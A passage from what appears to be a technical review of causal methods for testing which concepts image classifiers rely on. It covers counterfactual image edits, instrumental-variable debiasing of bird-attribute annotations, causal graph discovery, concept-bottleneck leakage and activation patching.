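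A second task used a known bias in photographs of skin, where coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four kinds of network to tell moles from melanomas. Half of the mole pictures in the biased training data contained a patch, and none in the unbiased data did. They then blended patches into melanoma pictures, varying them from transparent to opaque. The biased ResNet18 scored 0.0053 and on average changed its answer from melanoma to mole, while the unbiased one scored 0.0006. The other three kinds of network showed the same pattern. This is stronger evidence than the fur test because the edits used no generator and the unbiased networks barely reacted to the same edited pictures.

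A classifier's reliance on a concept can also change during training. Penzel and Denzler edited a photograph of a young face to have grey hair and measured how the edit affected an age classifier after each of 100 rounds of training. In a DenseNet121, the effect rose and fell sharply even in late rounds, although the network classified the unedited face correctly after every round. A result from one saved version of a network may therefore not hold for the next.

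### Finding a concept and then verifying it

Penzel and Denzler's method requires the user to name a property to test. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the properties to test from the classifier's behaviour. A generator makes the smallest change it can to each photograph that flips the label, and a vision-language model describes the difference between the two versions. A language model then reads all the descriptions, without being told what the labels mean, and proposes general patterns, such as red objects leading to label 1.

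The captions and the summary may contain errors, so GIFT tests each proposed concept. It first drops concepts that have little association with the label. For the rest, an editing model adds the concept to photographs that lack it and removes it from photographs that contain it. GIFT uses the resulting label changes to compute the causal concept effect and the probability that the concept is a necessary and sufficient cause (PNS). If the edits flip the label in the expected direction in 30 of 100 photographs and in the opposite direction in 10, the PNS is 30% and the causal concept effect is 30% − 10% = 20%.

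Zablocki and colleagues tried this on 12 classifiers with known rules, such as "contains a cyan object", using computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The true rule ranked first in 11 cases. In the other, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object", and the researchers had to combine the two by hand to get the true rule, "red metal object". When they captioned each picture separately instead of describing the differences between pictures, the method missed most of the rules.

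GIFT can rank concepts well and still greatly underestimate their effects. If a classifier follows its rule perfectly, adding or removing the right object should flip the label every time, and the PNS should be 100%. For the 11 correct rules, the PNS ranged from 24% to 72%. Some of the shortfall may come from classifier errors, but much of it probably comes from failed edits, such as those that left a second metal object in the scene.

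The table shows some concepts that GIFT found for a classifier that labels CelebA faces "old" or "young". Association is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that disappears once the predicted label is known.

| Concept | PNS | Causal concept effect | Association with "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 7.0% | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Receding hairline | 5.0% | 2.0% | 29.9% |
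| Wrinkled neck | 3.5% | 3.0% | 28.1% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 25.4% | 24.6% | 61.4% |
| Glasses and wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 28.9% | 26.8% | 65.6% |

Glasses had the weakest association of the four single concepts but the largest effect, which correlations alone would not have revealed. Zablocki and colleagues take the generally low values to mean that the classifier does not depend on any single feature. The higher values for combinations are consistent with this interpretation, but weak edits would also produce low values.

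GIFT also found a planted bias in a classifier that predicts from dashboard camera images whether a car can turn right. From its training data, the classifier had learned to answer "cannot" whenever there were vehicles on the left. A language model's hypotheses did not include this bias, and people who looked at ordinary pictures and predictions did not find it, but 65% of people who saw the counterfactual pairs did. GIFT listed "dense traffic in left lane" with an effect of 45%, behind "dense traffic" with 51%. Adding dense traffic usually puts cars in the left lane too, so the higher value does not show that traffic elsewhere matters more. Adding cars only to the other lanes would separate the two effects.

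### Minimal sets of concepts

GIFT's users have to combine concepts by hand. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for combinations automatically. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the label when all other listed concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. These are the sufficient and necessary sets of the pixel methods, with concepts in place of pixels. "Harbour" alone was enough to keep the label for some photographs of ships, as was "forest" for some photographs of deer.

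Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes from the picture just before it chooses a label. They translate this list into the embedding space of CLIP, where a phrase such as "a photo of a harbour" also has a position, and remove the part that points in the phrase's direction. To keep the search manageable, they assume that once the original label has been recovered, restoring another erased concept never changes it. They report evidence for this, although the corresponding assumption fails for pixels, as with the ladybug that became a newt.

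The results depend heavily on the erasure technique. With three different techniques, a search limited to two concepts found an average of 3.5, 10.4 and 259 contrastive explanations per picture for a ResNet18 and photographs of cars. Canizales and colleagues also note that erasing one concept can change the strength of others, so editing embeddings instead of pixels does not eliminate side effects.

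### Direct and total effects

Most of these tests try to change one concept and keep the rest as they are. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* lets one change cause others, so setting "young" to 0 can also add grey hair and glasses. For each CelebA photograph, a causal model by Anna Rodum Bjøru and colleagues gives the probability of every combination of hair and glasses, and the image generator StarGAN draws the corresponding faces.

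Their measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a face that the classifier labels "young", it is

P(label would be "old" under do(young = 0) | this photograph, actual label "young").

One of their examples is a woman without glasses or grey hair. The classifier gave her aged face these labels:

| Aged face | Label |
|---|---|
| No grey hair or glasses | Young |
| Grey hair | Old |
| Glasses | Old |
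| Grey hair and glasses | Old |

Ageing the face while holding hair and glasses fixed does not change the label, so the direct effect is 0. This test leaves out changes that come through grey hair and glasses, which the total effect includes. According to the causal model, ageing would have given this woman at least one of them with probability 0.121. The label would then be "old", so the probability of sufficiency is 0.121.

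Letting the other concepts change in response to an edit, rather than holding them fixed, made little difference on average. Ageing was sufficient to change the label with a probability of 0.972 when the other concepts could change and 0.966 when they could not. The difference was larger for make-up and a classifier of "attractive" faces. For young women without make-up whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, adding make-up was sufficient to change the label with a probability of 0.410 in the causal model and 0.353 with the other concepts fixed. In the causal model, make-up can also change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

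Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because, unlike the direct effect, it does not depend on which concepts the analyst lists. If "young" is the only concept listed, its direct effect equals its total effect. Adding every visible sign of age to the list reduces the direct effect to 0, because "young" then affects the classifier only through the other listed concepts.

That is an advantage, but the total effect depends on facts about people as well as on the classifier. Few of the celebrities in CelebA have grey hair, so the causal model assumes that 77% of people never go grey. A more realistic figure would raise the woman's total effect, even though the classifier would be the same. The direct effect therefore seems the better measure of how much the classifier relies on a concept, as long as the analyst states which other concepts stayed fixed. The total effect is more useful for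 predicting how the output would change if the person really aged.

It also needs more assumptions. A language model helped choose the directions of the arrows. Even with the arrows fixed, the data only narrow the woman's total effect to between 0.121 and 0.138. The single value depends on equations the researchers chose because they seemed reasonable.

Bjøru and colleagues also changed single concepts. Adding grey hair was sufficient to change the label from "young" to "old" for 58% of men but only 18% of women. They compared the results for the attractiveness classifier with TCAV. Among young women labelled unattractive, adding arched eyebrows changed the label in only 3.4% of cases, although the concept's TCAV score was 0.995 out of 1. They suggest that correlated concepts influenced TCAV. A simpler possible explanation is that TCAV ignores how much a concept raises the classifier's score,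 and a tiny rise would rarely change the label.

### Edits that change more than was asked

Editing a photograph sometimes has visible side effects. When Penzel and Denzler tried to change the brightness of the background but not the fur, their editor changed the animal more than the background in one photograph and replaced the animal in another. StarGAN has only two age categories, so it can make a person who is nearly old look younger even when the analyst wants to change only the hair. Its pictures with grey hair were also poorer in quality, which Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the measured effect of grey hair.

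Penzel and Denzler cite the causal hierarchy theorem as a theoretical reason to expect such problems. Under this theorem, data on what occurs together do not generally determine what an intervention would do. For example, a generator trained on photographs in which grey hair appears mostly on wrinkled faces may add wrinkles along with grey hair. Their editor learned from artificial before-and-after pairs, which should help, but they suspect that few of those pairs showed background edits.

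Bjøru and colleagues reduce the risk by training StarGAN on all the concepts in their causal model together, which encourages it to keep grey hair and age separate. This doesn't help with concepts outside the causal model. They also note that if the generator and the classifier are trained on the same biased photographs, the generator may merge two concepts under one name, and the test could then miss the classifier's bias. Zablocki and colleagues assume that their edits leave other concepts relatively unchanged.

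Russo and colleagues instead compare the edited and original photographs as collections. They use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's activations and is 0 for identical collections. The distance was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They conclude that removing the concepts caused the drops in confidence. However, the same edits cut the classifiers' confidence by about half on average while barely affecting the distance, so an artefact strong enough to influence a classifier could also go unnoticed. A low distance shows that the edited collection looks normal overall, but individual edits may still have changed more than one concept.

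The most common check is to look at the edited pictures. This catches edits that replace the dog, and it can change the result. Penzel and Denzler checked the edits of ten dark cats by eye. For these cats, the network trained on dark cats scored 0.012 for fur colour, compared with 0.0047 for all dark cats, probably in part because failed edits lowered the overall average. But people cannot see everything a classifier reacts to, and nobody can inspect tens of thousands of edits.

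Repeating a test with a different editor is a further check, but the four projects mostly don't do this. Two results for glasses suggest that it would be worthwhile. In GIFT's test of an age classifier, glasses had the largest effect of any single concept, whereas in Bjøru and colleagues' test, adding glasses to faces labelled "young" changed only 0.2% of the labels. Both classifiers were trained on CelebA, but they were different networks, and GIFT also counted the removal of glasses, so the editors may not be the cause of the gap. Running both editors on one classifier would show how much of it they explain.

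Reber and colleagues' remedy for texts is to compare two rewrites with each other, and this would also help here. If StarGAN first redrew the face with all its concepts unchanged, its unwanted tendency to make faces look younger would affect both pictures being compared.

Some tests can avoid generated content altogether. After the failures with backgrounds, Penzel and Denzler darkened or brightened the pixels by a fixed formula that had more effect towards the edges of the picture. Even so, the strongest versions made the unbiased network label some dogs as cats, perhaps because the formula also affected the animals. For another test, they photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. CLIP matched each toy best to its name when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Image-editing software could not have caused this difference,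 but the method works only for changes that a person can make in front of a camera.

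## Debiasing concept explanations from labelled data, without editing images

Some researchers avoid the side effects of editing by using unedited photographs that people have already labelled with concepts. They then use statistics to separate each concept from whatever accompanies it. Much of this work uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers marked 312 attributes, such as a green back or a spotted wing, as present or absent in each photograph and noted how certain they were.

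The surroundings can mislead the annotators as well as the network. In one photograph of a Pelagic cormorant, the colour of the scene and its reflections led the annotator to mark the bird's back as definitely green, a colour unlikely for this species. A network trained on many such annotations could learn to predict a green back whenever the picture is greenish. The surroundings are then a confounder, because they affect both the pixels and the annotation.

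In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) proposed a correction for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts. The correction needs only the species labels that come with the dataset, not new images.

### The species label as an instrument

The idea comes from econometrics. In this version of the job-training example, with invented numbers, nobody has measured motivation, but a lottery decides who is offered a place. Of all the winners, 70% enrol and 60% find work. Of all the losers, 20% enrol some other way and 50% find work. Motivation cannot explain the difference in employment, because it is equally common among winners and losers. The 50-point gap in enrolment therefore produced the 10-point gap in employment. If the course helps everyone equally, it raises the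 probability of finding work by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The lottery is an instrument because it is correlated with enrolment, independent of the confounder, and connected to employment only through enrolment. Two-stage regression does the same calculation in a form that extends to many variables. The first stage predicts enrolment from the lottery, which gives 0.7 for every winner and 0.2 for every loser. The second stage regresses employment on these predictions instead of actual enrolment, and the slope is again 0.2.

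Bahadori and Heckerman use the species label as the instrument. Their causal model has a label y, true concepts d, annotated concepts c, an image x and an unobserved confounder u:

d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

The species determines the bird's true concepts, apart from individual variation ε_d. The context u distorts the annotations and also affects the image. The term f₃(y) represents the label's direct effect on the image, since a photograph may show features of a species that no listed concept describes. The crucial assumption is that u is independent of y, so that misleading light, for example, is equally common for every species.

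Substituting the first equation into the second and averaging over all photographs of one species gives

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + E[ε_d].

The last two terms are the same for every species, because neither u nor ε_d depends on y. Apart from a constant, the average annotation for a species is therefore free of the confounder. This average is the debiased concept, and the rest of the method follows from it:

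1. Average each concept's annotations over all training photographs of a species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image, instead of the annotations of that particular image.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from the predicted concepts. Because the concept predictions are uncertain, draw 25 samples from their estimated distribution for each picture and average the results.
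4. To explain a picture, subtract each concept's mean over all pictures from its predicted value, which also removes the constant, and rank the concepts by what is left.

For the cormorant, the annotation for "green back" was 1.0, the species average was 0.12, and the debiased network predicted 0.11. For "green upper tail" the three values were 1.0, 0.07 and 0.16. The method also fills in missing information. The annotation for the back of one ivory gull was 0.5, the code for a part that is not visible, and the network predicted 0.08, close to the species average of 0.06.

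These values are more plausible than the annotations, but they do not show that the network used the bird's back to predict them. The network's training target was the same for every Pelagic cormorant, so it only had to recognise the species.

Bahadori and Heckerman suggest also using the averages from step 1 instead of the individual annotations in TCAV, but they report no experiment. All photographs of a species would then have the same value for "green back". The resulting concept vector could easily reflect something else that the green-backed species have in common.

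### Tests on simulated data and on birds

In the simulation, the labels, concepts, confounders and images were lists of 100 random numbers, linked by random linear equations. The confounder contributed about as much to the annotations as the true concepts did. Models trained on the raw annotations made biased predictions however much data there was, while those trained on debiased annotations came closer to the true concepts. With enough data, they recovered the true concepts perfectly only when the label and the confounder affected separate parts of the data. In other cases the image mixes the two effects, and debiasing the annotations cannot separate them.

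This test confirms the algebra, but the debiased version was almost certain to pass it. The confounder was independent of the label by construction, and the score measured agreement with f₁(y), which the debiased version learns to predict.

For the birds, Bahadori and Heckerman converted the annotations to seven levels, from 0 for "definitely absent" to 1 for "definitely present". As evidence of a problem, they predicted each annotation in two ways, from the image with a ResNet-152 and from the species average. The image gave the better prediction for 112 of the 312 concepts. The concepts with the largest gaps all concerned colour, such as a green back or a pink upper tail, and they point out that the surroundings can easily affect colour.

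A more innocent explanation is that the image shows things the species label does not, such as whether this particular bird is male or female. It also shows whether the back is in view, which matters because a hidden part gets a value of 0.5. Bahadori and Heckerman present twelve photographs in which debiasing helped. In seven of them, the annotations for the most affected colour concepts were all 0.5, so the network may have learned to recognise when a bird's back is hidden.

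| Result on test photographs | Trained on individual annotations | Trained on species averages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation between image-based and label-based concept values, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same, ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |
| Correct species among the top five predictions | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The first two rows measure how well the image-based predictions agree with the species averages, not with real birds or even the annotations. Because the network in the last column was trained on those averages, some increase in agreement was almost guaranteed.

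The gain in accuracy is more impressive, but part of it probably has the same source. A list of 312 averages practically identifies a species, so a network that learns to predict the list is learning to recognise species. A control would be to assign each species 312 random numbers and train the network to predict those. If accuracy rose as much, the gain would not be evidence of better concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applies a similar test to other models by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance. However, a popular "label-free" design, which gets its concept values from CLIP instead of from annotators, still used the shuffled concepts to identify the class.

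Bahadori and Heckerman tested their rankings with a version of ROAR. They set the lowest-ranked concepts of each picture to zero, retrained the network that predicts the species and measured what share of its original accuracy remained. This share was higher for the debiased model. Both models did reasonably well even with 95% of the concepts masked, which leaves about 16. However, the ranking differs between pictures, so the choice of the remaining 16 can reveal the species, much as a selector's choice of a single pixel can reveal a digit. Rankings based on species averages are probably more alike within a species, which would make the species easier to infer from this choice and could explain some of the debiased model's advantage.

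### What averaging over a species removes

The original concept bottleneck models had already used species-level concepts for the same photographs, but to reduce noise in the annotations. Koh and colleagues considered the annotations noisy because each came from a single crowdworker without expert knowledge of birds. Some crowdworkers call a belly red and others call it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. They kept the 112 concepts that were present in at least ten species after the vote. These are not the same 112 concepts as those that the image predicted better.

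A debiased concept is essentially this vote before rounding, which would turn the cormorant's 0.12 into 0. But Bahadori and Heckerman compare their method only with training on individual annotations, so their results do not show whether the unrounded averages improve on the vote. Koh and colleagues' models named the right species on the first guess for 76% to 80% of the photographs, far above 49.3% in five guesses, although the networks and training procedures also differed.

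Both versions discard real differences between birds of the same species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions where males differ from females or young birds from adults. In the causal model, this variation is ε_d, which belongs to the true concept d, and averaging removes it together with the confounder. If half of the photographs of a species show red males and half show brown females, "red" has an average of 0.5, and the explanation for every bird of that species uses this value, whether the bird is red or brown.

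The loss would be more serious in medicine. For their knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used separate annotations for each image. If they had averaged the bone-spur annotations over all knees with the same arthritis grade, any two patients with that grade would have had the same target, and a doctor would have learned little from the concepts beyond the grade.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) tested whether networks trained on Koh and colleagues' 112 concepts use the right part of the bird to predict each concept. When they edited the bill out of a photograph, the network still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It predicted two of the three even when the whole head was missing. In a similar test with traffic signs, removing the digit 1 hardly affected the prediction for "number 1", but removing the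 digit 2 lowered the predictions for both digits.

These edits are single examples, but Heidemann and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with computer-drawn shapes. When two shapes, a torus and an icosphere, always appeared together in training, the network later recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. It had apparently learned to detect the torus and predict both shapes. This began only at correlations of about 0.9 with the full training set, but at lower correlations with less data. They had some early success training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to pictures that contain only one of the two. This is harder with species-level targets, because the concepts never vary separately within a species.

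### Context that depends on the label

If the context depends on the species, the confounder no longer drops out as a constant:

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u) | y] + E[ε_d].

In an invented example, neither of two species has a green back, but 60% of the photographs of the first and 10% of those of the second show the bird above green water. If annotators mistakenly label the back green in half of those photographs, the species averages are 0.30 and 0.05. The "debiased" concept then separates the two species by their surroundings, and more data would make these wrong values more precise without correcting them. Even the cormorant's average of 0.12 may be partly due to reflections that are typical of seabird photographs.

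This severely limits the method's use for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut predicts the label in the training data and so cannot be independent of it. The method can remove the influence of cloudy weather if all species are photographed under clouds equally often, but it cannot remove the influence of a hospital token or of the backgrounds in Waterbirds. It is better described as a way to clean up annotations. Bahadori and Heckerman say that the choice between their method and that of Goyal and colleagues depends on which assumptions fit the problem.

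Koh and colleagues tested species-level concepts where the context does depend on the label. They cut the birds out and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The concepts helped because many species share each one, so it appears on many backgrounds in training. But the bottleneck models still made at least twice as many species errors as on the original photographs, and their concept error rate rose from about 3% to about 7%. Their concept predictions probably relied partly on the background, though the new images may also be harder for other reasons.

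The direct arrow from label to image causes a separate problem. If lottery winners also received interview coaching, the two-stage calculation would attribute the coaching's effect to the course. In the bird model, the label affects the image through features that are not on the list of concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman are right that this does not affect the species averages, but it does affect step 2, because the network can predict an average from any sign of the species, whether or not it is a listed concept. To measure how much the concepts leave out, they suggest training another network on the errors that remain after step 3 and checking how much it improves accuracy.

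### Learning a causal graph from the predictions

A debiased bottleneck model is a new classifier, so its concepts explain its own predictions rather than those of a network already in use. Sani and colleagues study an existing network. They make a table that lists each image's annotated features and the network's prediction. They then apply FCI, an algorithm that learns causal graphs from data and allows for hidden confounders. This method does not assume that the confounders are independent of the label. It needs only predictions from the network, so an outside auditor could use it on a proprietary system.

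FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or among images that agree on some of the other features. The pattern of independences then determines some of the arrows on the remaining links. Sani and colleagues add only one piece of prior knowledge, that the prediction cannot cause the content of the image.

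| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The feature is not a cause, but something unmeasured affects both |
| Feature ○→ prediction | The feature is a cause, or something unmeasured affects both, or both are true |
| No link | The two are independent once certain other features are held fixed |

A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how observational data alone can sometimes rule out a feature as a cause. They generated 5,000 images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they appeared more often in images with a circle or a horizontal bar. A ResNet-18 learned to predict the label with 81% accuracy, about the best possible because the label was partly random. The researchers then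 left circles out of the feature table to simulate a missing annotation.

FCI returned a ○→ link from vertical bars to the prediction and a ↔ link between rectangles and the prediction. Horizontal bars make rectangles more common, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be associated with it too. But they are not, among images with the same vertical-bar label. The association between rectangles and the prediction must therefore come from a feature missing from the table, in this case the circles. The ↔ link shows that rectangles don't affect the prediction and that a feature is missing, which a ranking of the listed features could not show.

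Sani and colleagues sorted the bird species in the CUB photographs into nine groups, such as sparrows, and trained a network that identified the group with 87% accuracy. They merged the 312 attributes into 26, ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute had a → or ○→ link to the prediction. Wing shape and wing pattern had the most stable links, followed by tail shape. A second network classified chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not with about 75% accuracy. Of seven findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung) had the most stable links to its prediction. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because these findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

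The counts combine ambiguous ○→ links with definite ones, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. A feature with a ○→ link in every resample would look perfectly stable, even though hidden confounding could explain the whole association. When most links are ambiguous, Sani and colleagues conclude that the chosen features and assumptions are not enough to identify the causes, rather than that the analysis has failed.

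The selection of the scans adds to the problem. There were only 239 X-rays, and those without pneumonia came from reports that listed no findings, so every atelectasis, infiltration or effusion in the data occurred in a patient with pneumonia. A network that recognised the pneumonia scans by a metal token would therefore also have given higher scores to scans with an effusion. The diagnosis is not in the table, so FCI would have to detect it as a hidden common cause from the pattern among seven findings.

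The method is also vulnerable to the annotation errors that worried Bahadori and Heckerman. If crowdworkers often get throat colour wrong, images with the same recorded throat colour still differ in their actual colour. Conditioning on the recorded colour then does not hold the actual colour fixed, and FCI may keep a link that it should have removed. The method also assumes that influences never cancel exactly, though they did for the average score in the invented example where cars lowered the output. Its arrows do not give the size of an effect. Sani and colleagues suggest checking the arrows by editing images realistically, which brings back the difficulties that observation was supposed to avoid, but for far fewer features.

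### A causal model that imitates the classifier

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) explains single predictions using a causal graph over concepts. It trains a second network to imitate the classifier through structural equations. This network computes one background variable for each concept from the image, and training pushes these variables to be independent of each other. Each concept's value depends on its background variable and its direct causes in the graph, and the concepts together determine the imitated score. To explain a prediction, one intervenes on a concept in these equations and recomputes the score. The original classifier stays unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. On a CUB task, that classifier found 79% of the warblers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 67% for a concept bottleneck model.

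The imitation's output differed from the classifier's score by 0.06 on average, or by 0.01 in a version that receives the classifier's score as an input. A fairly small error is easy to achieve here because only about 13% of the birds are warblers. If the classifier's average score is close to that share, always outputting 0 would give an average error of only about 0.13. The evaluation also covers only unedited pictures, so it does not test whether the classifier would respond to a changed concept as the equations predict. The graph has to come from an expert or an algorithm such as those in the FCI family, and errors in it carry over to the explanations.

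Moreira and colleagues also require that the concepts fully account for the classifier's behaviour, which they admit is a strong assumption. *MCCE* (2024) tries to relax this assumption by estimating the bias from unobserved concepts, and uses a linear model to relate the concepts to the classifier's output.

### Missing concepts and leakage

A set of concepts is complete if the image contains no further information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real sets are usually incomplete. A list of animal features without "scales", for example, makes reptiles hard to identify. Training for accuracy then rewards a model for hiding the missing information in the values of other concepts. This is task leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga defines as

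I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

where C_i is the true concept and Ĉ_i the model's version of it. In words, the predicted concept carries more information about the label than the real one does.

By this definition, debiasing with species averages risks leakage. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most 1 bit of information about the species, while an average that differs slightly for each of 200 species can carry up to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A predicted value of 0.11 for "green back" may therefore identify the species more than it describes the back. Majority votes limit each target to 1 bit, but the network's predictions are still continuous and can carry more.

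*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the remedy of allowing only yes-or-no concept values as ad hoc. This restriction tends to lower accuracy when concepts are missing, because the model then cannot use the rest of the image. Other designs avoid the loss by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed values that pass information from the image straight to the final stage.

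A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label the predicted concepts carried than the true ones. The score was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a probabilistic version. ECBM, a third design, scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so little extra label information leaked into them.

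Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, and even necessary, as long as correcting the concepts still improves the predictions. The proposed way to ensure that it does is to train the model to predict well after a user has corrected every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that users rarely correct all the concepts, and show that correcting only some can make predictions worse.

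For example, suppose a green tint makes a model wrongly predict a green back, and the side channel records the tint. The final stage may learn to treat "green" as "not green" in tinted pictures, and vice versa. If a user corrects the concept to "not green", the side channel still carries the tint, so the final stage treats the corrected value as "green". Verghese and colleagues prove that such damage can be arbitrarily large no matter how close a model comes to meeting the conditions that were supposed to make leakage harmless.

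They then trained models with side channels on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes, correcting them all lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its initial value at some point. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each individual correction that raises the loss, which reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. In general, the less information the 50 concepts carried about the species, the more harm the corrections did.

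The share of harmful orders makes the damage sound worse than it was, since any rise in the average loss counts as harm. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the harm arises because changing one concept while the other values stay the same can produce a combination that was absent from the final stage's training data. This also affects tests of whether a bottleneck model relies on a concept. When someone overwrites the concept, part of the model's response may come from the unusual combination.

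## Changing the network's internal states to test what it relies on

Researchers can overwrite the numbers an ordinary classifier computes on the way to its scores, even though it has no list of named concepts to overwrite. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, cuts a picture into 196 patches, represents each patch as a token, and adds a class token, from which it normally computes its answer. Each token is a list of 768 numbers, so each of the network's 12 layers outputs about 151,000 numbers.

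Probes can find information in these numbers that the network does not use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions in a layer. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show which direction, if any, matters. To find out, an analyst has to change the activations along a direction and check whether the output changes.

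The direction most useful to a probe can be very different from the one that most affects the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an extreme example from one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both pictures and text. Randomly chosen directions distinguished two kinds of task with an average accuracy of 82.5%. The direction with the strongest effect on the output had an accuracy of 54.0%, where guessing would give 50%. None of 100 random directions affected the output as strongly.

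### Copying activations between pictures

The standard internal experiment is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains as two inputs and three runs. Take a street photograph with a bicycle (the source) and the same photograph without it (the target). The analyst runs the network on both and stores the activations. The third run uses the target again, but at one layer l the analyst replaces the activations at a chosen position i with those from the source:

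h̃_target(l, i) = h_source(l, i).

The rest of the network then computes a score as usual. If the score for "bicycle" moves towards the source picture's score, the copied activations carry something that distinguishes the two pictures. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where a change can still affect the output. The swap is a do-intervention on one step of the network's calculation.

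Causal abstraction uses the same swaps to test a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer. The analyst writes the hypothesis as a small causal model with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the state of that part should change the network's output exactly as changing the variable changes the causal model's output.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a classifier returns "bicycle" if a picture contains a wheel or a handlebar, and that certain activations in layer 5 encode whether there is a wheel. To test this, an analyst runs the classifier on a picture with a wheel, but replaces those activations with the ones from a picture without a wheel. The label "bicycle" should disappear if the picture with the wheel has no handlebar, and stay if it has one. If the label disappears in both cases, the hypothesis is wrong, even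 though the activations affect the output.

### A network that counts

The counting experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, by Lianghuan Huang and Yingshan Chang, is the most direct comparison of probing and patching in an image classifier. Their 12-layer network counted black squares and rectangles on a white grid with 100% accuracy. They compared pictures that differed only in the number of objects. For example, one picture had a square and a rectangle, and the other had only the same square.

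| Token copied between the runs | Layers where copying changes the count | Layers where a probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object present in only one picture | Early | Final |
| Object present in both pictures | Middle | Final |
| Class token | Final | Middle and final |

The second row is surprising because the square looks the same in both pictures, yet copying its middle-layer token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. By that layer, the token apparently carried information about the rest of the picture. The pattern held for 20 pairs of pictures.

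Two of the mismatches have fairly simple explanations. If the network computes its answer from the class token alone, changing the object tokens after the last layer cannot affect the output, however much a probe can read from them. Huang and Chang suggest that swapping the class token in the middle layers has no effect because later layers are still adding information to it from the other tokens, which would overwrite whatever the analyst copied in. The token's content may still be useful, since the lack of an effect shows only that the network can recover from the swap.

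*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 workshop paper by Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, makes the same distinction for shortcuts. An automatic method searched a network trained with a shortcut for recurring visual patterns that might encode it. These patterns predicted the label on biased pictures but stopped predicting it when the bias changed. They were still separable in a second network trained without the bias, so a network can represent a shortcut pattern without having learned it as a shortcut. In a different experiment, weakening the patterns changed what the predictions depended on, which provided the evidence of reliance.

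### Following a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used patching to test how long a cue's effect can still be undone at the place where the cue entered the network. They studied a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the outlines of the planted cues are known. They paired each picture with a version without the cue, such as the same bird on the opposite type of background.

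At each layer, they copied the partner's activations into the run on the original picture, but only at the cue's location:

h̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻.

Here h⁺ stands for the activations from the original picture and h⁻ for those from its partner. The mask M is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere. Two measurements describe each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's location:

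L = Σ_(u in cue) ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖ / Σ_(all u) ‖h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)‖,

where u is a position in a feature map or a token. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes:

W = (z(x) − z_swap) / (z(x) − z(x without cue)),

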